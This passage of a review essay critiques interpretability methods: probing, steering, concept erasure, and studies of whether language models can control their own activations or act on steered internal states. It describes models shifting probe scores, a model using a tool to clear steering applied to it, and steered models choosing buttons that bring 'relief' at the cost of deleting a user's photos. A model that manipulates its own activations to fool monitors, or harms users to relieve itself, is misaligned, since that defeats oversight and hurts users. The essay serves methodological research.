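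A crossed design worked better. Gao and colleagues extracted a direction under each of the six letter assignments, averaged the six and restored the original length. Averaging largely cancels the effect of the letters but preserves the judgement. On the original letters, the steering effect fell from 4.62 to 1.26, close to the 1.0 estimated for meaning above. When the models had to answer with the words "taboo", "normal" and "expected" instead of letters, the effect rose from 2.85 to 3.91. Llama and Gemma now followed meaning more than the index, but Mistral still slightly favoured the index.

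### Removing the options altogether

A direction can pass a relabelling control and still fail to change what a model does when the prompt has no answer options. Gao and colleagues tested directions for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy that an earlier study had published for two Llama-2 chat models. Swapping the letters A and B left the effects of the hallucination and refusal directions at 94% to 110% of their original size, so those effects did not depend on the letter.

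They then let the models answer freely and had three other language models rate the answers from 0 to 10. The hallucination direction raised the rating by 1.60 points. The refusal direction, which had clearly shifted the multiple-choice answers, changed the rating by −0.13 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. The sycophancy direction raised the rating by 1.11 points, although it had not shifted the multiple-choice answers towards sycophancy. The ratings agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample of 180 answers.

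So the refusal direction's success depended on the multiple-choice format, though not on which letter stood for refusal. The direction may have made the model more likely to choose a written description of refusing without making it actually refuse.

### Scores whose meaning the model can guess

A number can also be a label. In neurofeedback experiments, people watch a signal computed from their own brain activity and learn to change it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to test whether language models can report and control their own activations.

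They took sentences describing moral and immoral behaviour and averaged the model's activations over each one. Then they projected the average onto a chosen direction and turned the result into a label of 0 or 1. The model saw up to 256 sentences with their labels and had to do one of three things:

- predict the label of a new sentence
- write a new sentence that would produce a given label
- shift its activations towards a given label while the experimenters dictated the sentence

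The models did best when the direction came from a logistic-regression probe for morality. They did less well on principal components, most of which had no clear meaning, and worst on components that accounted for little of the variation in the activations. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that the models can monitor and control some of their activations.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, objected that the examples reveal what the labels stand for. If sentences about helping people are labelled 1 and sentences about harming them are labelled 0, any reader can guess that 1 means "moral". A model told to imitate label 1 can then write a kind sentence, and ordinary processing of that sentence will produce "moral" activations. The better results for the morality direction don't rule this out, because a direction with a readable meaning is also the easiest to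 guess from examples.

Aoki and colleagues argue that the third task has this problem too, even though the model cannot choose its words. A model told to imitate label 1 may prepare a moral sentence before the experimenters overwrite its answer, and its activations may reflect that sentence. The activations would then really have changed, but only because the examples indicated which topic to prepare for.

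### A fixed sentence and a bare score

Aoki and colleagues removed the examples. They told a model to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and to maximise a score, without telling it how they computed the score. The score was the output of a probe for sentiment, morality or truth, on a scale from 0 to 100. In a second condition they showed the model 100 minus the output, and in a third they showed it random numbers.

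In the sentiment experiment, the probe's output at the middle layer rose over the session in all three conditions. Without the reversed and random scores, a reader could have mistaken this rise for successful control. The normal and reversed scores at the last turn are the informative ones to compare, because a model that controls its activations should move the two scores in opposite directions.

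Aoki and colleagues made this comparison for four models, three kinds of probe, five layers and two measures, one of which was the model's own judgement of the sentence. The difference was statistically significant in the expected direction in 45 of the 120 cases. All the effects were small (less than half a standard deviation for the probe) and varied a lot between models. They conclude that the models did not show reliable control.

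Forty-five significant results is still far more than chance would produce, so the models did respond to the scores, perhaps to their ordinary meaning. The instructions present a high score as good, so "Score: 90" reads as praise and "Score: 10" as criticism. As the sentiment probe's output drifted upwards, the normal score rose and the reversed score fell. A model in the normal condition would therefore read more praise, which could make the sentiment of its activations more positive even if it made no attempt to control them. This explanation would fit the sentiment data producing 24 of the 45 significant results.

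The models reproduced the sentence only 93.7% of the time, and different wording in the remaining cases could have affected the probe.

### An outside writer and scores with no obvious meaning

Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. They defined 42 readouts of a model's activations, and only six came from probes for a named concept. Most of the others, such as a random combination of minor principal components, were hard to guess from the text. They scaled each readout so that 100 points covered nearly the whole range of values that ordinary sentences produce.

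In the first experiment, a model wrote sentences to raise or lower a score computed from its own activations or another model's. Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points within 20 turns, and Qwen3.5-27B moved its own by 11. But both models moved other models' scores by similar amounts without access to those models' activations. Trial and error was apparently enough, even for scores without an obvious meaning. A model's ability to move its own score in this task is therefore not evidence that it has access to its own activations.

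The second experiment again fixed the sentence, this time by inserting it as the model's reply, so the wording could not vary. Baldelli and colleagues asked ten models to raise the score in some sessions and lower it in others. For each kind of session they also ran control sessions with random scores. Their measure was

control = (real − random when told to raise) − (real − random when told to lower)

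where "real" and "random" stand for the average readout under each kind of score. A drift that occurs in every session cancels within the brackets. An effect of real scores that is the same under both instructions cancels between them.

After 30 turns, three models showed a small effect, with Qwen3.5-27B reaching 1.8 points, Qwen3.6-27B 1.1 and Gemma-4-31B 0.4. The other seven stayed within 0.2 points of zero. Most of the readouts were unrelated to sentiment, so praise is a less likely explanation here than in the earlier study. Baldelli and colleagues can't rule out that random scores act differently under the two instructions, and they don't know how the three models produce the effect.

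They also ran every session with and without an explanation of how they computed the score, which is like adding and removing a label. The explanation made no difference to the two Qwen models, so their small effect does not depend on being told what the score measures. Gemma's effect at the last turn appeared only with the explanation. The explanation may have provided a target that Gemma needed, or its wording may have produced the effect.

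### Zones with meaningless names

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, went furthest in keeping labels away from the model. They wanted to know whether models act on positive and negative internal states. They expected direct questions to produce answers learned in training, so they attached a steered state to a meaningless name and looked at what the model chose afterwards.

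Berg and Kaiser's direction was the difference of means between short passages about positive states, such as contentment and relief, and passages about negative ones, such as dread and frustration. They cleaned it with neutral text. Each session used two zones with random names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". Over 12 turns, six per zone, the prompt told the model which zone it was in and asked it to describe its present experience there. They steered the model in only one of the zones. Finally, with the steering off, they asked the model which zone it would like to continue in.

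Neither name describes the states, but the model soon writes its own labels. Under negative steering, one model described its zone as "downright terrifying", and it could read that description when it made its choice.

Berg and Kaiser separated the text from what the steering left behind in the model's memory. For every token it processes, a language model stores vectors called keys and values, which later tokens consult through attention. This store is the KV cache. Steering changes the stored vectors as well as the words. If S is the steered zone, U the unsteered one and c the cache that the model uses when it chooses, the choice margin is

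m(c) = log p(S | c) − log p(U | c)

A positive margin favours the steered zone. To measure the effect of the words alone, Berg and Kaiser fed the finished transcript through the model again without steering and computed the margin from the new cache. Subtracting this from the original margin gives the effect of the hidden state:

Δm = m(original cache) − m(unsteered cache)

In OLMo-2-32B, the most closely studied model, both effects grew with the signed strength of the steering. The words alone shifted the choice, and the steered cache shifted it further.

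### Fixing the text

The words in that design still came from a steered model, so they might have contained something that made the hidden state matter more, such as a mood that matched it. In a second design, the model wrote all its descriptions without steering. Berg and Kaiser steered it only when they fed the finished text through it again, so every condition in a session had the same words.

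In one of these sessions, OLMo-2-32B had a margin of 1.78 without steering, so it gave one zone 86% of the probability shared by the two zones. Positive steering in that zone raised the margin to 3.53, or 97%. The hidden state therefore added 1.75 to the margin, although the model would have named the same zone without it. Berg and Kaiser assigned the steered zone at random, so this kind of prior bias averages out over many sessions.

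Hidden steering shifted the choice by a similar amount in both designs. The effect was robust in five of the seven models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. Changing the question to which zone to avoid reversed the effect in every model that had shown one, and Qwen3-32B also responded to steering under this question. The reversal is expected if steering made a zone better or worse, but not if it only made the models more likely to name the steered zone.

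Berg and Kaiser also replaced the descriptions with empty replies, so the model read only that it was in a certain zone. The valence direction still had a larger effect than any of 24 random directions in every model except Gemma-3-27B. In another test, they took text written under positive steering and reversed the steering when rebuilding the cache. This could turn the model against the zone with the more cheerful descriptions, which suggests that the hidden state can outweigh the words when the two conflict.

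Berg and Kaiser also replaced the valence direction with directions for indoor or outdoor, large or small, and fast or slow, keeping everything else the same. In the five models with a robust effect, these directions moved the choice less than the valence direction did. Some of them shifted it the same way with either sign, which suggests a general aversion to steered zones. These results fall in the cell of the two-by-two table where the direction produces the effect.

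A model can contain the direction without it having much effect on choice. The valence directions in OLMo-2-32B before and after its training as an assistant were almost identical (cosine similarity above 0.99), but the effect on choice was small before that training and appeared mainly during preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers.

### A tool with an uninformative name

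In a final experiment, Berg and Kaiser let OLMo-2-32B remove the steering itself. They told it only that they had applied an "adjustment" and gave it a tool to clear any adjustment from its next response. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns under full negative steering, 21% under half-strength negative steering, 4% to 5% under positive steering and about 7% under random directions.

The phrase "clearing an adjustment" suggests a return to normal, so it isn't neutral. But the wording was the same in every condition, so it can't explain why negative steering led the model to use the tool more often. The model's own replies might explain it. Steering was on while the model wrote about how things were going, and the model could read those replies before deciding whether to use the tool. Berg and Kaiser did not separate the effect of the text from that of the hidden state in this experiment,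 so the experiment is weaker evidence about hidden states than the choices between zones are.

### Whose state was it?

The fixed-text design rules out a label in the visible text, but the steering could have left a kind of label in the cache. Adding a positive direction while the model reads about Zone K7 might store the information that the zone is pleasant. The model would later use this information much as it would use a written description, so the result would not be evidence that the model had a state of its own.

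Berg and Kaiser tested this by rewriting the visits in the third person. The prompt now said that someone called Maya was in the zone, and they steered the model only while it processed the passages about her visits. The table shows how much steering Maya's visits moved the model's own choice, divided by the effect of steering the model's own visits:

| Model | Main measure | Range over different wordings of the question |
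|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-32B | 1.08 | 0.93 to 1.15 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.01 | 0.73 to 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.64 to 1.05 |

A model acting on a record of its own state should have given more weight to its own visits, but no model consistently favoured them.

When Maya and the model both visited the zones in the same conversation, steering Maya's visits had 88% of the effect of steering the model's own visits in OLMo-2-32B, and 80% in Qwen2.5-32B. But in OLMo-2-32B, random directions also had more effect when the steered visits belonged to the one choosing, so the difference may come from the model giving more weight to the chooser's visits in general.

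The models also had to predict which zone a third person, Sam, would choose. Sam had never been to either zone, yet the steering moved this prediction at least as much as it moved the model's choice for itself. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the state mainly becomes a value of the zone that applies to whoever is choosing.

We would expect this if the steering had stored a description of the place. To test this further, researchers could tell an unsteered model that one zone is pleasant, then ask it the same questions about itself, Maya and Sam. If its answers shifted in the same proportions as under hidden steering, there would be little reason to think the steering had given the steered model more than a description.

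## Adding or removing a direction: does an intervention settle what it means?

Berg and Kaiser changed their models' choices by adding a direction to the activations. This evidence differs from a probe's score, because a probe can detect information that the model computes but never uses. Many researchers therefore follow a successful probe with an intervention. Adding the direction, called steering, tests whether it can change the model's behaviour, and removing the direction tests whether the behaviour depends on it.

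*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, distinguishes three levels of evidence. A property is weakly decodable if a probe predicts it on more data of the same kind. It is strongly decodable if the same probe still works after the experimenter changes the inputs that determine the property. It is steerable if moving the activation along the probe's direction changes what the model does. *Representation Without Control* (2026) correctly calls decoding and steering together a strictly stronger test than either alone, but a confounded direction can pass both.

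### Steering and removal with two coordinates

In the earlier example, each activation was (c, 3s), where c was the concept and s a surface property, and the difference of means was (2, 4.8). A text with neither property has the activation (−1, −3). Adding the difference of means gives (1, 1.8), so the model will now act as if the concept were present, even though the added direction is 67 degrees from the concept axis. The surface property has changed too, but an experimenter who measures only concept-related behaviour won't notice.

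Removal can be even more misleading. To remove a direction, the experimenter subtracts the part of each activation that lies along it. This turns (c, 3s) into

(0.85c − 1.07s, 0.44s − 0.36c)

After the removal, the concept coordinate depends more on the surface property than on the concept. In the 90% of texts where c and s agree, its size falls from 1 to 0.21 and its sign flips. A model that used only the sign of this coordinate would go from making no mistakes to being wrong in 90% of texts. A model that used only the sign of the surface coordinate would still give the same answers, although that coordinate has shrunk from 3 to 0.09 in most texts. Removing a direction that mostly represents the surface property therefore breaks the behaviour based on the concept here.

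### Removing the wrong features

Kumar and colleagues proved that real removal methods can fail in this way, because a probe may use the features of a correlated task even when the concept's own features are enough to predict the concept. A popular removal method trains a probe, projects its direction out of the activations, and repeats this many times. Kumar and colleagues showed that the first projection either mixes the two sets of features or damages the wrong set. Later projections cannot repair this, and enough of them can destroy all the information in the activations.

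They tested this on the contradiction task, where the concept to remove was negation, meaning the presence of words like "no" and "never". They first trained a classifier for contradiction on data in which negation did not vary, so it had no reason to use negation, and removing negation should not have harmed it. Its accuracy did not collapse when negation and contradiction agreed in 50% of the examples used for removal, which means that they were uncorrelated. At every higher rate tested, from 60% to 99%, its accuracy eventually fell to chance. The activations contained little about negation, so the removal probe predicted it from the features for contradiction, and the projections removed those features.

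Amnesic probing treats a drop in performance after removing a concept as evidence that the model used it. Here it would have given the wrong answer. Stopping the removal at the first drop in accuracy does not solve the problem either. In an artificial data set with 80% agreement, the classifier at that point relied on the unwanted concept more than it had before the removal, and changing the concept in the text moved its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

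### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated projections with a single formula. It changes the activations as little as possible while removing all their covariance with the concept. Both classes then have the same average activation, so a linear probe trained with a standard loss can do no better than one that ignores the activations. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) calls this property linear guardedness.

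LEACE is closely related to residualising. If the experimenter knows the concept label of every text, the smallest change that removes all linear information about the concept gives the residuals of an ordinary regression of the representations on the label, plus a constant. Standard LEACE learns its formula from labelled texts and can then edit unlabelled ones.

The guarantee is narrower than it may seem. In the two-coordinate example, using LEACE to remove the concept turns (c, 3s) into

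(0, 3s − 2.4c)

The concept coordinate is gone, and the other one averages zero in both classes. But it equals 0.6 when both properties are present and −0.6 when both are absent, so its sign still identifies the concept in 90% of texts, with an AUC of 0.81. Training a logistic regression would not find this rule, because the rare exceptions, with values of −5.4 and 5.4, exactly offset the common cases. A later layer of the model could still use the sign. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that a linear score can be informative by AUC even when the class averages are equal. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) proposes a method for the broader problem of nonlinear recovery.

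LEACE can also damage a correlated property. In most texts, the surface coordinate has shrunk from 3 to 0.6, so a model that used only this coordinate would start making mistakes if there were some noise. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) addresses this by also preserving the covariance between the activations and a second label. The method tends to preserve accuracy better when the two labels are strongly correlated, but it protects only a property that someone has labeled.

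The same problem affects a result in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), which studies failures of language models on medical tasks. Erasing a direction with LEACE reduced performance by 3.6 percentage points, and the damage was specific to that direction. The paper concludes that this rules out a purely correlational explanation. But LEACE would also have damaged features correlated with the erased property, so performance could have dropped even if the model used only those features.

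### Good detectors can be poor levers

The best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole series of directions in three models, using the formula

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Here Σ describes how activations vary within each class. When λ is small, the formula gives less weight to directions along which texts of the same class differ widely, which usually helps classification. As λ grows, the result approaches the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions at strengths that changed the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

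For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But the best probes shifted the models towards true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the two were about equally effective at shifting the models.

Failed steering is therefore weak evidence against a probe. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) notes that a model can represent a concept in a form that does not line up with its output. Jayabahu found a possible example in the game with allies and rivals. The direction trained on both kinds of trial decoded the secret bit perfectly, but adding small amounts of it had no effect in two of the setups.

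A probe direction that steers a model poorly may be only slightly more accurate than one that steers it well. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large effect on later layers. Steering improved substantially, while median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

### Steering without decoding

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, expected to find many cases where a model contained an answer but steering failed to bring it out. He tested 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, on six models. Each steering vector was the average activation on prompts with worked examples minus the average on prompts without them. To check whether the answer was already present, he used the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to an earlier layer. He counted each method as successful if its accuracy exceeded 10%, and he scored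 the lens as correct if the answer was among its ten highest-scoring tokens.

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens does not find the answer | 10 | 1 |

In the ten cases of steering without decoding, the lens tested for a particular answer, such as "Paris", while the steering vector probably carried an instruction, such as "name the capital". These cases therefore do not show that a concept direction can steer a model when a probe cannot detect it. A probe for which task the model is performing would match the steering vector more closely.

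The lens may also have missed some answers. Steering made the base Llama-3.1-8B name the right capital up to 88% of the time, but even then the lens detected it in at most 7.8% of cases at any layer. The two figures should be similar close to the output. They may differ because the steering score counted an answer anywhere in the first five tokens, while the lens test checked only for the answer's first token.

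Nadaf also trained a small nonlinear probe, which found the answer in five of the ten cases. Comparing it with a control task saved him from a serious error. For the colours of objects, the probe had the right answer among its top ten 82% to 88% of the time, but the control reached 88% to 99%. There are so few possible colours that a probe can score well by listing the common ones, whatever the object is.

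### Different vectors with the same effect

Even when steering works with one direction, another may work equally well. In our example, if the surface coordinate doesn't affect a model's behaviour, adding (2, 0) has exactly the same effect on that behaviour as adding (2, 4.8), so testing it can't show that the second vector is confounded.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, state this as a general result. For a small steering strength α, the model's output scores are approximately

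o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

where the matrix J describes how each output score responds to small changes in the activation. If there is a vector u with Ju = 0, then v and v + u have the same effect, as does v plus any multiple of u. Infinitely many vectors then steer equally well.

The mathematics is simple, but it applies only if such a vector exists for the prompts in question. Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how activations varied over 200 prompts, rather than measuring J directly, and found that most dimensions were nearly unused. But activations from 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 dimensions, and Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096, so they would have found this even if every dimension affected the output.

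They also tested the claim by steering two models for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, with and without an added random vector perpendicular to the steering vector. The trait scores differed by an average of only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. The outputs still differed, though, and in Qwen2.5-3B the extra vector moved the next-token scores about as far as the original steering had. The experiment shows that different vectors can have similar effects on one trait, which is a problem for identifying a direction by that trait alone.

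They also compared two sentiment vectors for Llama, found by different methods, that had a cosine similarity of −0.54 but produced similar sentiment scores. If the part of the second vector perpendicular to the first had no effect, the second vector should have moved sentiment in the opposite direction, about half as far. Either the perpendicular part had a strong effect or neither vector changed sentiment much.

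*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives more direct evidence that different directions can have similar average effects. Braun used seven types of prompt to build steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but no prompt type was clearly better on average. About a third of the test examples moved in the opposite direction to the one intended. Which examples responded best also depended on the prompt type, so vectors with similar average effects can still affect individual examples differently.

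### How many random directions?

Adding any large enough vector can change what a model does, so researchers compare a concept direction with random directions of the same length (matched norm). Sadeghi and Becker also matched the directions by their side effect on neutral text, since two vectors of equal length can disrupt a model to different degrees.

Their experiment on factual questions shows why steering should be compared with a random direction. Steering towards "unknown" raised the rate at which three models declined to answer by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points on questions they had answered wrongly and inconsistently. A random direction raised it by only 7, 9 and 1 points. On questions that the models could sometimes answer, steering towards "unknown" corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of errors, while the random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%, so there is little reason to attribute the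 corrections to the concept.

One random direction gives a rough idea of what an arbitrary push does, but a percentile needs many. If k of N random directions have an effect at least as large as the concept direction's, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

A p-value of 0.05 therefore requires at least 19 random directions, and 0.01 requires at least 99. Small sets also leave the concept direction's true percentile uncertain. If none of 24 random directions matches the concept direction's effect, up to 12% of all random directions might still match it (with 95% confidence). With 100 random directions, the number used in the pain study described below, the limit is 3%.

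### Neighbouring concepts

More random directions make the percentile more precise, but they do not make the test harder to pass. Suppose our two coordinates belong to an activation with 4,096 numbers. The difference of means has a length of 5.2, and a random vector of that length typically moves any one coordinate by only 5.2/√4096, or about 0.08. The table shows what happens to the text at (−1, −3):

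| Direction added, all of length 5.2 | New coordinates | Model acts as if the concept is present | Model acts as if the surface property is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 1.8) | yes | yes |
| Concept only | (4.2, −3) | yes | no |
| Surface property only | (−1, 2.2) | no | yes |
| Typical random direction | close to (−1, −3) | no | no |

The confounded direction moves the concept coordinate about 25 times as far as a typical random direction, so comparing it with a thousand random directions instead of a hundred would not reveal the confound. The surface-only direction is a much better comparison. If it changes the measured behaviour just as much, the confound is enough to explain the result. In a multiple-choice test, for example, the surface-only direction could be one for the answer's letter.

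Directions built from real texts are generally stricter controls than random ones, because they follow differences that the model represents. Berg and Kaiser used such directions for indoor versus outdoor and fast versus slow, but those concepts are far from pleasure and distress. For a pain direction, fear, sadness and disgust would be stricter choices. The experimenter should build them with the same method as the pain direction, from texts of the same length and format, and match their strength or side effect to that of the pain direction. If the fear direction makes a model avoid a task as much as the pain direction does, the model may be responding to unpleasantness in general.

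If the pain and fear directions affect a behaviour equally, the pain direction may still represent pain, because frightening stories often include injuries and the fear direction may therefore represent some pain too. To separate the two, the experimenter can measure both requests for pain relief and requests for protection. If the pain direction mainly increases the former and the fear direction mainly increases the latter, general unpleasantness cannot explain the difference. The experimenter would still have to check that the directions do not simply make the model more likely to use the words "pain" and "danger".

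## A worked case: the pain direction

Researchers have run most of the controls described so far on a single direction. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) reported a direction for pain in 25 open models and found that steering with it made models choose harmful actions. Other researchers reran parts of the work within weeks. The third version of the paper adds many controls and explains the harmful choices quite differently from the first.

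### The sentences and the direction

The main data set has 200 short first-person texts, 20 in each of ten categories. Five categories describe pain: physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive. The other five are controls: fear, negative emotion, bad states of the world, bodily sensations that don't hurt, and neutral events. "The knife slices into my finger" is a pain item, and "The footsteps behind me get closer" is a fear item. Every text ends with "I feel:". A second data set has the same ten categories but follows fixed templates more closely.

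Tagliabue and colleagues averaged the last-token activations for the pain texts and subtracted the average for all five control categories combined. They cleaned the result as Sofroniew and colleagues cleaned their emotion vectors, but used the control texts instead of neutral ones. The models came from five families and had 2 to 72 billion parameters. On held-out texts, the direction separated pain from the controls with AUCs of 0.91 to 1.00 on the main set and 0.82 to 0.94 on the templated one. These AUCs come from each model's best layer, so they are slightly inflated.

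They also wrote extra sets of texts for confounds that the five controls miss, including sadness, intense positive experiences and injuries that cause no pain. On a scale where pain texts average about +0.7 and controls about −0.7, the painless injuries scored between −0.4 and +0.3, depending on the model, which is about 20% to 70% of the way from the controls to the pain texts.

Injury is more than a minor confound in some models at the last token, which Tagliabue and colleagues used to build their pain direction. They call it minor because the effect fades when they average the activations over all tokens.

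### What averaged word vectors can do

Barenholtz applied the same recipe to averaged static word vectors of the same sentences:

| | Main set | Templated set | Pain against intense positive experiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword classifiers | 0.73 | 0.67 | not reported |
| Static word vectors | 0.85–0.88 | 0.77–0.80 | 0.66–0.71 |
| 25 language models | 0.91–1.00 | 0.82–0.94 | separated in every model |

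An independent review produced the keyword figures and concluded from them that the separation was not lexical. The results from the static vectors show that this conclusion was premature. The static vectors also put the painless injuries well below pain, at −0.67 to −0.07, so a direction can pass that control without a language model. The language models' clearest advantage over the static vectors is on the positive experiences.

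In the third version of their paper, Tagliabue and colleagues tested four static embeddings themselves and got AUCs of 0.84 to 0.88. They accept that words alone are enough to separate the two sets of sentences, but argue that word vectors lack other properties of the direction.

The two data sets give similar directions in the language models, where their cosine similarity averages +0.61, but much less similar ones in the static embeddings, where it averages only +0.14 to +0.30. This is evidence against an explanation based on averaged words, but it doesn't show that the shared direction represents a state of pain. Every text ends with "I feel:", so the model uses the last activation to predict a word for a feeling. The shared direction could therefore represent "the next word will be something like *hurt*". Such a direction would appear in both data sets in the language models but not in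 the static embeddings, because an average of word vectors doesn't predict the next word.

The figure of +0.61 also depends on the baseline subtracted, and rises to +0.92 when both data sets use the same neutral texts as the baseline. Tagliabue and colleagues give the static figures only for the original recipe, so some of the contrast may come from differences between the two sets of controls.

### Harm to the model and suffering in the user

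The other property is who is being harmed. Tagliabue and colleagues wrote 420 short conversations in 21 categories. In eleven categories, someone mistreats the model, for example with insults, gaslighting or threats to shut it down. In five, the user is suffering, for example from grief or a kidney stone, and the remaining five are neutral. The researchers read the activation just before the reply and standardised the scores within each model, so that each model's scores across the 420 conversations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

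| | Harm to the model | User's suffering | Neutral | Harm minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 language models | +0.43 | −0.60 | −0.35 | +1.03 |
| Four static embeddings | +0.04 to +0.18 | −0.12 to +0.48 | −0.58 to −0.23 | −0.44 to +0.30 |

In all 25 language models, harm to the model scored higher on the pain direction than the user's suffering did. The user's suffering scored higher on the directions for fear and negative emotion. Averaged word vectors can't explain the gap, since both kinds of conversation use similar words for distress.

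But the conversations differ in the type of harm and the grammar as well as in who is harmed. The model receives hostility, while the user suffers grief, abuse and illness. People also insult the model in the second person but describe their own troubles in the first.

To test the effect of grammar, Tagliabue and colleagues wrote 60 kind messages to the model in the second person. These averaged −0.03, compared with +0.43 for harm. They still scored 0.32 above the neutral conversations, about 40% of the rise that harm produces. Being addressed directly may therefore account for part of the effect, but not all of it.

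They then redirected the insults. "You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot", so the user now aimed nearly the same words at themselves:

| | Aimed at the model | Aimed at the user by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Anger and insults | +0.58 | +0.12 |
| Denial of personhood | +0.70 | +0.19 |
| Rude critique | +0.25 | −0.15 |

The neutral conversations scored −0.36 in this comparison, so redirecting the insults removed about half of their rise above neutral. Fear and negative emotion fell much less. Wording therefore can't be the whole explanation. However, the rewrite changes the grammatical person as well as the target, and a user who berates themselves may also seem to be suffering.

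Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, avoided the change of person by quoting the same 20 insults and threats in three settings. In one, the user said them to the assistant; in another, the user was about to say them to a coworker; and in the third, the user's partner had said them to the user. For three of the 25 models, Ferrara compared each setting's quotes with neutral requests in the same setting.

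At the late layers where Tagliabue and colleagues extracted their directions, insults to the assistant scored well above neutral requests but below the same insults to the coworker or the user. Ferrara then rebuilt the direction at every layer. Harm to the assistant clearly scored highest in 15 of 64 layers in Qwen2.5-32B, 6 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and 3 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, mostly in the first half of the network. So whether harm to the model scores highest depends on the layer, at least for these 20 sentences.

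Even where the direction appears to track harm to the model, "the model" may be the wrong description. Tagliabue and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the assistant spoke every line and the user was about to reply. The gap between harm and the other speaker's suffering barely changed, at +0.98. The gap also remained when they told the model it was Marie Curie or a talking teapot. These results would fit a direction for harm to whoever speaks next, although it's unclear whether the models adopted the characters.

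As with the emotion vectors, the scores come from just before the reply, so the direction may partly reflect the kind of reply that follows, such as sympathy or an apology. This could help explain the surprising result that users in physical pain scored −1.43, lower than casual chat. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that physical pain is less central to how models represent pain. Wording may also contribute, because this category ranked between 16th and last of the 21 with the static embeddings too.

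Comparing first- and third-person descriptions gives better evidence that the direction encodes more than a topic. Pain sentences in the main set averaged +0.84 in the first person and −0.07 in the third, whereas three of the four static embeddings showed no real drop. Ferrara also compared pain sentences with controls in the same grammatical person, which removes any general effect of pronouns. The difference between pain and control sentences was still about twice as large in the first person as in the third.

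### Similarity to fear depends on the baseline

A probe for pain could just be detecting unpleasantness. Tagliabue and colleagues first argued against this, citing a cosine similarity of only +0.12 between the pain direction and a fear direction. But when they subtracted the same neutral texts from both, the similarity rose to +0.58.

A simple example shows why. Let n be the average activation for neutral texts, and let every unpleasant category add a shared component a. Pain also adds a component p of its own. Fear adds f, negative emotion adds e, and bad states of the world add w. Harmless bodily sensations add only b. Suppose that a, p, f, e, w and b are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. The averages for pain and fear are then

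pain: n + a + p

fear: n + a + f

Subtracting n from both gives a + p and a + f. Their dot product is 1 and each has length √2, so the cosine similarity is 1/2.

The original recipe subtracts n from fear, but it subtracts the average of all five control categories from pain. Three of the five contain a, so that average is n + 0.6a + 0.2(f + e + w + b). The pain direction becomes

p + 0.4a − 0.2(f + e + w + b)

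The subtraction removes more than half of the shared unpleasantness and tilts the direction away from what is specific to fear. The new direction has a dot product of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 with a + f and a length of √1.32 ≈ 1.15, so its cosine similarity with a + f is 0.2/(1.15 × 1.41) ≈ 0.12.

| Subtracted from pain / from fear | Example | Language models | Static word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All controls / neutral texts | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.01 to 0.05 |
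| Neutral texts / neutral texts | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.54 to 0.61 |
| All controls / all controls | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 |

The close match is partly luck, since the example gives all components the same length and ignores the cleaning step. But the example shows that the subtraction alone can produce the low similarity. The static vectors follow the same pattern, so it isn't evidence of anything beyond word associations.

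Both figures can be useful, +0.58 for describing how similar the models' activations are for pain and fear texts, relative to neutral ones, and +0.12 for describing the vector that Tagliabue and colleagues later added to the models.

The same arithmetic affects the comparison with sadness, which has the largest remaining similarity to pain (+0.38). Sadness was not among the five controls, so the subtraction removed nothing specific to it. In the example, a sadness direction a + s, where s is sadness's own component, would have a similarity of 0.25 to the pain direction, twice that of the fear direction. Some of the apparent closeness of pain and sadness may therefore come from the choice of controls.

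### Buttons that promise relief

Tagliabue and colleagues next used the direction to steer all 25 models as they completed neutral prompts ending in "I feel:". As the strength increased, the completions moved from vague discomfort to statements about being worthless or a failure, but they almost never mentioned bodily pain. Ferrara repeated this with Llama-3.1-8B, and none of 160 completions contained a word for physical pain. At the usual strength, 9 of 10 completions contained words like "guilty" or "stupid". Based on this effect alone, "worthlessness" would be a better name for the direction than "pain".

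They then tested choices in three Qwen2.5 models. They gave the model two buttons with arbitrary names, such as "guitar" and "piano", and described what each one did. After each user message, the model had to name one button. The descriptions paired relief from pain with various downsides. For example, one button "relieves your pain" but deletes the user's poems and photos of their children, while the other flips a switch connected to nothing.

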